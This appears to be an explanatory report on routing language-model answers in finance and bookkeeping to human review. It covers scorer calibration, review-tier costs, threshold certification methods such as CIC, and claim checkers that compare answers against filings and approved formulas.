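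The raw scores also need calibration. For four of the unseen models, the average gap between the score and the actual share of correct answers was 26 percentage points. Hayes and colleagues reduced this gap using 100 marked answers per model. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, cut it to about 8 points, and isotonic regression, which fits a series of rising steps, cut it to about 6. Neither method improves the ranking, and a hundred marked answers are too few to verify an error rate as low as 2%.

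Scoring an answer takes about 0.1 seconds on one graphics processor. Marking accounts for most of the expense. If a senior analyst charges $50 per answer, marking 100 costs $5,000.

### One hundred questions in three tiers

In the investment example, Hayes and colleagues sorted 1,930 answers into a green tier for release, a yellow tier for a junior analyst and a red tier for a senior analyst. The green tier held 30% of the answers, of which 95.3% were correct. The yellow tier held 11%, with 72.9% correct, and the red tier 59%, with 12.1% correct. Per 100 questions, this gives:

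| Tier | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Assumed cost per answer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green: released | 30 | 28.6 | 1.4 | $0.50 | $15 |
| Yellow: junior analyst | 11 | 8.0 | 3.0 | $20 | $220 |
| Red: senior analyst | 59 | 7.1 | 51.9 | $50 | $2,950 |
| All | 100 | 43.7 | 56.3 | | $3,185 |

The average cost is $31.85 per question, compared with $50 if a senior analyst reads everything. About 1.4 wrong answers go out unread, and about 7 correct ones take up a senior analyst's time. The paper's total is $60,244, or $31.21 per question. Rounding does not explain the difference, because with 571 green answers, that total would require about 14% of answers to be yellow instead of 11%.

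The tier sizes and accuracies are measurements, but the three prices are assumptions. No analysts took part, so the example doesn't show how many errors a junior or senior analyst would correct. The $50 may be too low for the red tier, because seven out of eight answers there are wrong and the senior analyst would mostly be redoing the work.

The test data come from nine general test sets, which include competition mathematics, graduate-level science and short factual questions but no financial documents. The example uses 1,930 answers, but the main test set has only about 905 from these nine sets, and the paper does not explain where the rest came from. If some are answers to training questions, the results overstate how well the filter works. The AUROC in this example was 0.952, well above the 0.863 on the main test set. In a separate analysis of the main test set, only 88 to 90% of green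 answers were correct. Keeping the error rate among released answers at or below 5% there meant releasing 14 to 21% of answers, depending on the model, instead of 30%.

One of the 20 test sets, PRBench, contains professional questions from finance and law, but Hayes and colleagues left it out of the investment example. The scorer's AUROC on PRBench was 0.775, measured on 78 answers.

### The price of a missed error

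The $31.85 excludes the cost of wrong answers that are released. Bachar and colleagues included this cost in their formula for content moderation. They priced a missed error at about 1.6 times the cost of a review, based on the business a company loses when errors drive customers away. A wrong figure in an investment decision could cost far more. At $1,000 per missed error, the 1.4 errors per 100 questions add $14 per question, for a total of about $46. If the junior analyst also misses a quarter of the errors in the yellow tier, the total rises to about $53, which is more than it would cost to have a senior analyst read everything, assuming the senior analyst misses nothing.

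Chow's rule extends to this case by comparing three expected costs. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the loss from a missed error and m the share of errors that a junior analyst misses:

- release: 0.50 + pL
- junior review: 20 + pmL
- senior review: 50

With L at $1,000 and m at 25%, release is cheapest when p is below 2.6%, junior review when it is between 2.6% and 12%, and senior review above that. The average green answer has a 4.7% chance of error, so it should go to the junior analyst, and the average yellow answer has a 27% chance, so it should go to the senior analyst. Moving both tiers up this way lowers the total from about $53 to about $44.50. Some green answers probably have less than a 2.6% chance of error and could still be released without review, but the averages don't show how many.

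The middle tier saves little even at the paper's prices. Sending the 11 yellow answers to the senior analyst instead would raise the average cost by $3.30, to $35.15. If the junior analyst misses a quarter of the errors, the middle tier stops saving money once a missed error costs more than about $440. A firm that faces larger losses per error would do better with two tiers, unless its junior reviewers are nearly as reliable as its senior ones.

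Whether a quick review saves much time over a full one depends on the work. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) timed both in a system that drafts land records for government offices in Bangladesh. A page gets a quick check if the model gave every token in every field a probability of at least 0.99 and no validation rule raised a warning. All other pages get a full review, and nobody approves a page unread. On register index pages, the confidence rule sent 53% to the quick check, and 99.3% of those were entirely correct.

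On index pages, four operators worked 3.3 times faster than by typing when they did a quick check and 2.9 times faster when they did a full review. Most of that gain came from having a draft, and the routing added little. On complete land records, a quick check was 4.7 times faster than typing and a full review was 1.9 times faster. Relative to typing, a quick check therefore took about 40% as long as a full review for complete records and 88% as long for index pages. The 40% happens to match the ratio between Pinocchio's assumed prices of $20 and $50.

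A third route can also handle a different kind of doubt. Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers, and changing the written policy when it does not cover a case. In bookkeeping, a purchase that fits none of a company's accounts may similarly need a new account more than a senior reviewer.

### A model that is right 93% of the time

In Pinocchio's investment example, the answering models were right 44% of the time. Recent models do better on many financial tasks, but how much better varies widely. *FinGREAT* (2026) tests classification of material from financial filings, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 92.8% on it. On the harder, multi-step analyst tasks in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), the best model in June 2026 scored 58%.

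Suppose a model answers 93 of 100 questions correctly and the scorer sends the same shares of correct and wrong answers to each tier as before.

| Per 100 questions | Model right 44% of the time | Model right 93% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Green answers (wrong) | 30 (1.4) | 61 (0.2) |
| Yellow answers (wrong) | 11 (3.0) | 17 (0.4) |
| Red answers (wrong) | 59 (51.9) | 22 (6.5) |
| Released error rate | 4.7% | 0.3% |
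| Average cost per question | $31.85 | $14.60 |
| Saving against senior review of everything | $18.15 | $35.40 |

The saving nearly doubles because more answers are released without review. Most answers in the red tier are now correct, so a senior analyst reads about 15 correct answers to find 6 or 7 wrong ones. Releasing everything would cost only $0.50 per question in processing, but the 7 errors, at $1,000 each, would add $70 per question.

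Assuming that the scorer works equally well for both models is probably too optimistic. On test sets where models were right at least 65% of the time, Hayes and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.724, compared with 0.909 on sets of medium difficulty. On PRBench and two science sets, 17 to 22% of wrong answers scored above 0.8. If a fifth of the better model's 7 errors per 100 questions ended up in the green tier, 1.4 wrong answers would go out, as many as with the weaker model. At $1,000 each, they would raise the cost to roughly $28 per question, still well below $50.

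### Float's filter for bookkeeping

Toronto-based Float supplies corporate cards and expense software to Canadian businesses. Float's *Productizing Uncertainty* (2026) describes how the company decides which bookkeeping entries to automate. For each card purchase, a language model proposes a general ledger code, which names the account where the purchase belongs, and a tax code. A logistic regression then estimates whether the proposal is correct. Each customer has its own regression, trained on that customer's past transactions. For a new customer, the software automatically codes only the most obvious purchases at first, then codes more as bookkeepers review transactions.

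A person is involved whether the software's confidence is high or low. According to Float's help page, the software suggests an entry when its confidence is high and leaves the field empty when confidence is too low. A user accepts or declines each suggestion, and nothing reaches the books without approval. The company's blog, however, describes high-confidence entries as automated and says that only the others go to a bookkeeper.

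But users can accept many suggestions at once. One example on the help page shows 132 suggested tax codes. If 95% are correct, a user who accepts them all unread puts about 7 wrong codes into the books, or about 13 if 90% are correct. Once accepted, a suggestion looks the same as a code entered by hand. Float promises on its *AI & Automation* page that every decision is documented and auditable, so a firm should check that those records distinguish the two.

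Float sets its threshold so that at least 90% of automated entries are correct, which allows an error rate of up to 10% among released entries. Float calls the correct share "precision", but the precision of a review filter is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong. By Chow's reasoning, automating an entry with a 10% chance of error is worthwhile only if a wrong entry costs less than ten times as much as coding one by hand. That is plausible for a lunch expense filed in the wrong category, but less so for a wrong tax code that affects a return.

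In its launch announcement, Float (2026) reports 95% precision in a trial with more than 350 businesses. On 5,000 real transactions, it reports 90% for its system and 62% for an unnamed general-purpose model. These are the company's own figures. BetaKit's *Float launches agentic AI solution for corporate credit cards* attributes the trial results to Float and includes no independent test.

Float does not give the share of transactions that its system coded, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Suppose a model codes 1,000 transactions and gets 620 right. A filter that passes 500 of them, 450 of which are right, raises precision from 62% to 90% without improving the model. Bookkeepers must then code the other 500, although the model had 170 of those right. If the general-purpose model had to code every transaction while Float's system could skip the hard ones, part of the 28-point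 gap comes from skipping them.

### One scorer for everyone or one per customer

Pinocchio uses a single scorer for all models and questions. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether sharing a scorer reduces accuracy. They trained one scorer on answers from eight models and compared it with eight scorers that each specialized in one model, keeping the total amount of training the same. The shared scorer was better by 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC. They also found that models have little special ability to predict whether their own answers are correct. Qwen2.5-72B, which answered more questions correctly, was better than Llama3-70B at judging Llama3-70B's answers.

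Performance also depends on which models' answers are in the shared training data. When Hayes and colleagues trained only on answers from four strong models, the average AUROC on eleven unseen models was 0.649. Adding answers from three weaker models raised it to 0.814. A single firm would rarely have such a varied collection of marked answers.

But these studies used questions with the same right answer for everyone. In bookkeeping, one company may file a software subscription under office costs and another under research, and a scorer cannot determine which is right without the company's past entries. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), which tests models on journal entries for digital assets, found that most remaining errors were of this type. When the best of three attempts was counted, models got 97.8% of the base amounts right, but they often chose the wrong account or left out a line.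 Float therefore has a good reason to train on each customer's records.

Separate scorers have less data to learn from, and their results are harder to verify. If a small business checks 50 automated entries and finds 45 correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. An average over all customers doesn't establish the accuracy for any one of them. In the land-records system, 99.3% of quick-check index pages were correct overall, but the figure was below 99% in 5 of the 15 test villages. Munim and colleagues recommend starting each new village with a stricter threshold and auditing the pages that pass, much as Float starts cautiously with each new customer.

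Float also shares something between customers, but its accounts differ on how much. Float said in its launch announcement that businesses share no transaction data or coding decisions and that it calibrates each customer's model only on that customer's data. Its chief executive told BetaKit that users benefit from other finance teams' efforts as well as their own.

A firm can also combine the two designs by using a shared scorer to rank answers and its own marked answers to correct the probabilities. Hayes and colleagues tried this on subject areas left out of training. About 100 marked answers from the new area cut the average gap between score and accuracy from 27 percentage points to 5. The scorer still ranked answers less well than in areas it had trained on, and Platt scaling cannot fix that because it doesn't change their order.

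## Setting a threshold that limits errors among released answers

Suppose a firm chooses its threshold using 1,000 past answers that it has marked as right or wrong. One threshold would have released 500 of them, 10 of which were wrong. The observed error rate among released answers is 2%, but the rate for future answers could easily be higher. A threshold with a true error rate of 3.4% would still show 10 or fewer errors in 500 about one time in twenty. The firm has probably also tried many thresholds and kept the one that looked best, which makes a lucky result more likely.

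*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proposes a method called CIC that accounts for this luck. It takes any uncertainty score and finds a threshold with a stated limit on the error rate among released answers. Unlike Chow's rule, CIC doesn't need the score to be a true probability, because it only uses the score to rank answers.

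### How CIC chooses a threshold

The firm first chooses α, the highest released error rate it will accept, and δ, the risk it will accept that CIC returns a threshold whose released error rate exceeds α. It also needs a calibration set of the model's answers, each with its score and marked right or wrong.

For each candidate threshold, the software counts the answers it would release (n) and the wrong ones among them (k). The observed error rate is k/n. The software then calculates an upper confidence bound, a higher figure that allows for bad luck in the sample. At any one threshold, the true error rate is at or below the bound with probability at least 1 − δ. CIC can use either of two bounds:

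Hoeffding bound = k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Clopper–Pearson bound = the (1 − δ) quantile of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution

The Clopper–Pearson bound is the true error rate at which k or fewer errors in n answers would occur with probability δ. CIC picks the highest threshold whose bound is at most α, because that threshold releases the most answers. If no threshold qualifies, the firm has to review every answer.

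The formal guarantee is

P(no threshold returned, or true released error rate ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Dong and Shinnou write that, with at least this probability, any threshold CIC returns "satisfies the desired selection-conditioned risk guarantee". Selection-conditioned risk is their term for the released error rate.

With 10 errors in 500 accepted answers and δ at 5%, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate is about 3.4%, so the threshold fails a 3% limit even though the observed rate is 2%. It would pass with 8 errors in 500, or with the same 2% rate in about 850 answers. The Hoeffding bound for 10 errors in 500 is much looser, at 7.5%.

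Strict limits take a lot of data even when the sample contains no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n released answers would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. A firm therefore needs 299 released answers, all correct, to certify a 1% limit with 95% confidence. With one error it needs 473, and with six it needs about 1,180. If the threshold releases only 60% of answers, the firm has to mark about 500 to get 299 that count.

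### Correcting for the search

Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. With 20 thresholds whose bounds fail independently, the chance that at least one bound is too low could reach 64%, and a rule that picks the highest passing threshold may well pick one with a bound that is too low. CIC's theorem handles this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. The firm must also fix the list of thresholds before looking at the marks.

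*I-CALM* (2026) applies this correction to 101 thresholds, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The table shows how many more error-free answers the correction requires when δ is 5%.

| Limit on released error rate | Clopper–Pearson, one threshold | Clopper–Pearson, 101 thresholds | Hoeffding, one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 149 | 600 |
| 3% | 99 | 250 | 1,665 |
| 1% | 299 | 758 | 14,979 |

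According to *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the correction is very loose for this purpose, because neighbouring thresholds release almost the same answers.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The software starts with a strict threshold, moves to looser ones in a set order, and stops at the first one that fails. It can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses this method and notes that it works even if the error rate does not rise steadily with the threshold. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) warns that noisy estimates can stop the search too early. If a threshold releases only one answer and that answer is correct, the upper bound on the error rate is still 95%, so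 the search has to begin at a threshold that releases enough answers to have a chance of passing.

Dong and Shinnou say they do not divide δ because they use fixed-sequence testing. But their published algorithm tries every score in the calibration set, even after one fails, and keeps the highest one that passes, so their theorem does not cover it.

An experiment in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) suggests that correcting for the search over thresholds matters in practice. The researchers searched 100 thresholds on about 586 school science questions, with a 10% error limit, δ at 5% and no correction. For the model Qwen3-4B, the error rate on test questions exceeded the limit in 11% of 500 trials. The researchers attribute this to the small calibration set, but the Clopper–Pearson bound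 is valid for samples of any size. The uncorrected search is a more likely cause, along with chance variation in the test questions. Halving δ reduced the share of trials over the limit to 5.4%.

A firm can also split its marked answers in half, as *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does, using one half to propose thresholds and the other to test them in a fixed sequence. This makes the test independent of the search for thresholds, but only half of the marked answers count towards the bound.

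### Results on general-knowledge questions

Dong and Shinnou tested CIC on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set about everyday knowledge, and TriviaQA, where models write short factual answers. The uncertainty score was the semantic entropy of ten answers to each question. They split each dataset in half at random 100 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. The table gives results for four models on TriviaQA with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

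| | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate without a filter | 8.8% | 11.5% | 16.3% | 16.9% |
| 5% limit: splits that gave a threshold | 100 | 100 | 66 | 1 |
| 5% limit: released error rate | 4.0% | 4.2% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| 5% limit: coverage | 62% | 72% | 24% | 30% |
| 10% limit: released error rate | 8.8% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 10% limit: coverage | 100% | 94% | 52% | 57% |

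The choice of bound made a large difference at the 5% limit. With the Hoeffding bound, six of the seven models got no threshold in any split, and Llama-3.1-8B got a threshold in 48 splits.

Most of the average error rates are below the limit, but the guarantee is about how often a threshold breaks the limit, so averages test it only weakly. Dong and Shinnou do not report how often that happened or the δ they used. For Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA with a 10% limit, they report a mean error rate of 9.2% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. If the results are roughly normally distributed, about one split in eight was over 10%, although some of that excess would be chance variation in the test half.

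The one threshold found for Vicuna-7B gave an error rate of 5.7%, above the limit. On CommonsenseQA, CIC found a threshold for Vicuna-13B in only 14 of 100 splits, and their error rates averaged 5.5%. The guarantee allows this because every run without a threshold counts as a success. If 95 runs return no threshold and the other 5 return thresholds that exceed the error limit, CIC still meets its guarantee at a δ of 5%. A firm that gets a threshold after several failed attempts should therefore test it on new answers before using it.

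Some limits are out of reach for a given model and score. Kotte gives a formula for the smallest share of answers that any filter must withhold when the model's error rate μ is above the limit:

minimum share withheld = (μ − α) / (1 − α)

Qwen2.5-3B has an error rate of 16.3% on TriviaQA. To limit errors among released answers to 5%, a filter must withhold at least (0.163 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 12%, of the answers. CIC withheld 76%. Most of the difference arises because the score ranks many correct answers as more doubtful than wrong ones, and some comes from the safety margin in the bound.

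Confidently wrong answers can make an error limit impossible to meet. In the earlier test of Qwen3-8B on FinQA, 69.9% of answers were correct, and another 19% were wrong but unanimous, with a semantic entropy of zero. Any entropy threshold that releases some answers must release all of that 19%. Even if it also released every correct answer and no other wrong ones, the error rate among released answers would be 19 / 88.9, or about 21%. More data would not fix this for CIC, so the firm would need a different score.

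### False discoveries and conformal prediction

CIC closely resembles an earlier method, *COIN*, which Wang, Duan and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026. COIN uses the same two bounds, and its stated aim is to control the false discovery rate, which is the share of selected items that are wrong. For a filter, this is the released error rate. COIN requires every stricter threshold to pass as well, so it has the stopping rule that CIC's published algorithm lacks.

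The paper compares COIN with conformal alignment, which trains a separate model to predict correctness and then compares each new answer with the whole calibration set. On CommonsenseQA with a 15% limit, COIN released 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers, 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment. COIN's 85% is not comparable with CIC's coverage, which is a share of all answers. *COIN* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports using 10,956 questions from CommonsenseQA and 2,000 from TriviaQA. When COIN used only a tenth of TriviaQA for calibration, the released error rate under a 15% limit fell from 12.6% to 10.2% because the smaller sample made the threshold stricter than necessary.

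Several of the same researchers later called these bounds overly conservative. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, use a simpler rule: a threshold passes if k + 1 ≤ αn. With 500 accepted answers and a 3% limit, αn is 15, so a threshold with 10 errors passes. A 1% limit requires 100 error-free answers instead of 299. However, LEC limits the error rate averaged over all the calibration sets a firm might have drawn. A firm has only one calibration set, and the resulting threshold may have a higher error rate than the average. CIC's kind of guarantee seems more useful to a firm that must defend one particular threshold, though it requires more data.

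These methods are forms of conformal prediction or borrow from it. Conformal prediction is a family of techniques that use past cases with known answers to attach error guarantees to a model's predictions. The basic form produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, demonstrates this in *Monitoring LLM Uncertainty in Financial Services on AWS*. For each of 306 calibration questions, the software computes a score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It then finds the cutoff that about 90% of these scores do not exceed, which was 0.85. The set for a new question therefore contains every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. The software releases the answer if the set has only one option and sends larger sets to a person.

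The 90% applies to all the sets, so more than 10% of the answers that the firm releases can be wrong. Suppose 100 questions produce 50 single-option sets, which the firm releases, and 10 of the 100 sets miss the right answer. If all 10 are single-option sets, 20% of the released answers are wrong. In AWS's demonstration, on multiple-choice questions in four business and social-science subjects, 6 to 8% of single-option answers were wrong. Saeed and colleagues got worse results when they tested the approach on data that differed from the calibration set, including bank customers' queries and financial news. When they released single-option sets, the error rate exceeded a 10% limit in 9 to 14 of 27 tests, depending on the model. With a learned uncertainty score and a tested threshold, it exceeded the limit in 3 to 5.

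### When new cases differ from the calibration set

CIC's guarantee assumes that calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the cases is equally likely. It also requires the model and its settings to stay the same. These conditions fail when an investment firm takes on a new kind of client or changes its instructions to the model, or when the provider updates the model.

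Salem and colleagues set a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mixture in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. They had defined difficulty by the same score the filter used, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's score instead, the figures were 31% and 36%. In another test, they set the threshold, then changed the prompt so that Qwen3-4B reasoned step by step. The error rate was 20.3%, about twice the limit.

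Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another and found that the error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers. This was a hard test because the models got at least 40% of the new cases wrong.

The proof also assumes that the calibration answers are independent, which is doubtful for questions about company filings. If 500 answers come from 50 filings, one badly formatted table may cause ten errors. The sample then contains less information than 500 independent answers would, so the true bound is higher than the formula gives.

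Even if nothing changes, the limit applies only to the average error rate across all released answers. Suppose a firm releases 900 answers about annual reports, 18 of them wrong, and 100 about loan contracts, 12 of them wrong. The overall error rate is 3%, but the rate for loan contracts is 12%.

### Errors in the marks

A method can only limit errors that the grading identifies. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6. A test like this could easily accept a financial answer with one wrong digit, and CIC would then certify a threshold that releases such answers.

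Random mistakes in marking mostly waste reviewers' time by making the threshold stricter, which sends more correct answers to review. Most accepted answers are correct, so random changes turn more correct answers into apparent errors than the reverse. When Salem and colleagues changed 5% of the marks at random, coverage for Qwen3-4B fell from 85% to 57%, and at 10% it fell to 9%. The error rate also fell. *IntroConformal* (2026) found the same pattern in a filter for claims about images, where the share of withheld claims rose from 25% to 77%, and warns that systematic bias could instead make a threshold too permissive. If the people marking a calibration set miss a third of the errors, for instance because they rarely check units, a certified limit of 3% allows a true error rate of 4.5%.

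### The cost of keeping the guarantee

The most direct response to a change is to mark new answers and reset the threshold. When Salem and colleagues recalibrated after the prompt change, the error rate fell from 20.3% to 6.7%, but coverage also fell, from 67% to 36%. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on a new dataset with a 10% error limit. The filter released no answers when calibrated on 25 marked answers, 28% with 50, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500. A 1% limit would require far more marked answers.

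Separate thresholds protect individual groups but require many more reviewed answers. For a 1% limit on each of five document types, with 95% confidence that all five hold, each type needs 459 error-free answers after correction, or 2,295 in all. At $20 a review, that costs $45,900, compared with $5,980 for a single threshold over all types. Coverage also falls. With thresholds for each difficulty level, Salem and colleagues eliminated violations of a 10% error limit for Qwen3-4B in 500 trials, but coverage fell from 85% to 48%. The released error rate was only 1.8%, so the filter was withholding many answers that it could have released. For groups with too little data, their method uses the threshold of a broader group, which limits the average error rate across that broader group but not necessarily the rate in the small one.

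Monitoring can show when a threshold has stopped working. AWS notes that in financial services the correct answers may arrive weeks or months later, and suggests tracking the average size of the prediction sets in the meantime. In its demonstration, adding difficult questions raised the average from about 1.6 options to 2.3. This method requires no marked answers, but it detects only changes that make the model visibly less certain. Saeed and colleagues found that monitors based on confidence missed changes in how often each answer was the correct one. A test that compared the mix of predicted answers with past data caught 95 to 99% of these changes.

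Kotte tested a stronger monitor that uses a right-or-wrong mark for every answer, including the withheld ones, and releases answers only while the evidence indicates that the error rate is within the limit. It stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers. But a firm that marks every answer has already done the work the filter was meant to save. In normal use, reviewers mark only the withheld answers, so the firm learns least about the answers it releases. It can check those by reviewing a random sample. For a firm that releases 5,000 answers a month, checking a 1% limit takes at least 299 reviews, about 6% of the total, and costs $5,980 each month. Checking each of five document types separately would take at least five times as many reviews.

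## Checking financial claims against filings and approved formulas

A certified threshold limits how many wrong answers get through, but it doesn't identify the error in a flagged answer. Other filters check the answer against a source outside the model, such as a company's filing or an approved formula. They ignore the model's confidence, so they check a wrong figure like any other, even if the model repeats it every time. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that splits an answer into single claims and compares each one with the filing.

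### One sentence, claim by claim

Suppose a model writes that operating profit was $48.3 million in 2025, up 5% on 2024, helped by lower freight costs. FinGround searches the filing for relevant passages and tables and keeps row and column headings attached to the figures. An 8-billion-parameter language model then splits the sentence into claims and sorts them by type, which determines how FinGround checks each one. The types are numerical, temporal, comparative, computational, regulatory, and facts about a person or company.

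- **The figure.** The software extracts the value, unit, period and company, and looks for a table cell that matches. It finds 48,300 in the row for operating profit, under the heading "in thousands of dollars".
- **The period.** The cell is in the 2025 column, so the year is right. If the model had written 2024, the amount would appear in the table but the claim would be false.
- **The comparison.** The software recalculates the change: (48,300 − 46,000) / 46,000 = 5.0%.
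- **The freight costs.** No passage mentions them.

Each claim gets one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A claim is contradicted if it conflicts with the filing. Here the figure, the period and the comparison are supported, and the remark about freight is unverifiable. For derived figures such as margins, the software picks one of 47 formula templates, fills it from table cells and allows a difference of 0.5% for rounding. A firm could read that tolerance as a relative difference or as half a percentage point, and the choice matters for small percentages. If the model had divided by the wrong year's profit and written 4.8%, the claim would fail under the first reading but pass under the second.

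By default, FinGround rewrites contradicted and unverifiable claims and cites the table cell. In a test of 300 rewritten claims, 4.1% contained a new error. A flag-only mode skips the rewriting and seems better where a person has to answer for the result.

### FinGround's detection results and costs

Guo and colleagues tested the checker on FinHalu, a set of 1,200 questions with filing excerpts and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Three financial experts marked the answers claim by claim.

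| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| HHEM, a general classifier for support | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| FActScore, which checks all claims in the same way | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| FinGround | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o, which supplied FinGround's training examples | 94.1% | 95.9% |

Part of FinGround's lead comes from its financial training data. Giving HHEM and SelfCheckGPT some financial examples closed about a third of the gap.

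If a fifth of the claims are wrong, these figures imply that FinGround flags about 2% of correct claims. The paper's error analysis gives a false-positive rate of 6.1%, which cannot be a share of correct claims. That rate would fit the reported precision only if nearly half of all claims were wrong, and even among calculations, the type with the highest error rate, only 28.4% were. Hedged wording such as "approximately" caused 52% of the false alarms. Restated figures caused another 31%, because a filing can contain both the original number and the company's later revision.

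The missed errors tend to be close to the correct value. On 50 claims with values within 5% of the correct figure, recall fell to 71.4%. A stricter numerical test caught 89% of these near misses but raised the false-alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points.

FinGround costs $0.003 per question, compared with $0.047 for checking with GPT-4o, and 95% of questions take 3.8 seconds or less. Human review costs far more. FinHalu answers contain about four claims each, so with 2% of correct claims flagged, about 8% of fully correct answers would go to a reviewer. At $20 a review, this would add an average of about $1.50 per fully correct answer.

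On FinQA, the full FinGround system cut the share of contradicted or unverifiable claims to 3.6%, from 18.6% for GPT-4o reasoning step by step, but the accuracy of final answers rose only from 73.4% to 75.1%. A claim can match the filing and still fail to answer the question, for instance by correctly reporting a figure for the wrong business segment. Of the claims that FinGround marked as supported and released, 5.3% were wrong.

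In a four-week trial, 24 analysts at one firm asked the system 1,847 questions. They most valued explanations that showed the source's figure next to the answer's. Citations to a table cell let them verify a claim in seconds. They reported 27 missed errors, which the paper gives as a rate of 3.8%, although 27 is 1.5% of the questions. The true number may be higher, because the analysts could report only the errors they noticed.

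### Filed data in place of retrieved text

FinGround still relies on a language model to match claims with passages. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) reduces that reliance by using XBRL, a machine-readable format in which companies tag each figure with its meaning, period and unit. Companies also specify in the filing which items add up to which totals.

In one example, VeriFin checks an answer for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. The filing defines the total as research and development plus selling, general and administrative expenses. VeriFin adds the two tagged figures, $34,550 million and $27,601 million, to get $62,151 million, and accepts an answer within $500,000 of that total. It would reject $57,467 million, the total for 2024. If VeriFin cannot find a tagged figure or an authorized formula, it abstains.

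Qwen3-30B answered 600 questions. A language model acting as judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones. By the bound in the previous section, 304 accepted answers with no errors support an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate among accepted answers. This limit applies only to questions of this kind, which Hall and colleagues built from the same declared totals that the checker uses.

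Results are weaker for agents that search filings and calculate over several steps. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added checks on publication dates, units and the definitions of financial measures, and tested the system on such agents. Of the answers that FinVerify accepted, 76.7% were correct, compared with 56.4% for a language-model judge. The figure on the VeriFin questions was 99.8%.

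Guan and colleagues also had a language model classify 190 wrong answers from the agents, and no person checked its classifications. In 145 of the answers, or 76%, the evidence was missing, wrong or did not support the answer. Another 32 used a wrong definition or method, and only 2 had an error in arithmetic or sign. One agent divided the revenue of Caterpillar's Resource Industries segment by total company revenue and got 19.1%, when the right divisor, revenue from all reportable segments, gives 17.5%. Wang found far more computation errors on FinQA, but counted wrong divisors among them. Rerunning the arithmetic would not catch a wrong divisor, because the program would repeat the same division.

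### A loan without a term

A checker can also act before the calculation. *VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) lets a calculation run only under a contract, a file that defines one financial method. The contract specifies when the method applies, which inputs it requires, what values are plausible and which conventions the user must settle. It also contains the code for the calculation.

Suppose a client asks for the monthly payment on a $200,000 loan at 6% and doesn't give the term. The formula is

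payment = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where P is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of months. A program written by a language model needs some value of n to run. If it assumes 30 years, it returns $1,199.10. Over 15 years, the payment would be $1,687.71. The client sees a clean number and has no sign that the program guessed the term.

VerifiQuant's loan contract requires a principal, an annual rate and a term in years. The language model selects the contract and copies values from the question into those fields. If the question omits the term, ordinary code detects the empty field, stops and prompts for the missing value. If the model enters the rate as 6 instead of 0.06, a limit in the contract stops the calculation. A rate of 0.5 passes that limit but could mean 0.5% or 50%, so the system prompts for clarification. The log records the contract version, the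 values and the check that stopped the calculation.

Contracts can also supply default values for missing inputs. In two test questions with the number of shares removed, VerifiQuant used the contract's default of 100, the number of shares covered by one stock option contract. That was legitimate because the contract declared the default. Another contract wrongly marked a necessary input as optional, with a default of zero, and the system does not check for that kind of mistake when it runs. Language-model calls generated all 250 contracts in the study, and automatic tests screened them. A firm that wants to call its formulas approved would need qualified staff to read them.

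### When the question should not get a number

Ko and colleagues compared VerifiQuant with two programs that used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and received the same four candidate contracts for each question. The plain program used the contracts as reference material and wrote its own code. The prompted program also had the list of checks in its instructions. The researchers altered clean questions to make 80 that should not get an unqualified number, and counted how often each system gave one anyway.

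| Problem (20 questions each) | Plain program | Prompted program | VerifiQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Implausible value | 90% | 30% | 8% |
| Unsettled convention | 95% | 80% | 22% |
| Request outside the task | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| All | 49% | 28% | 10% |

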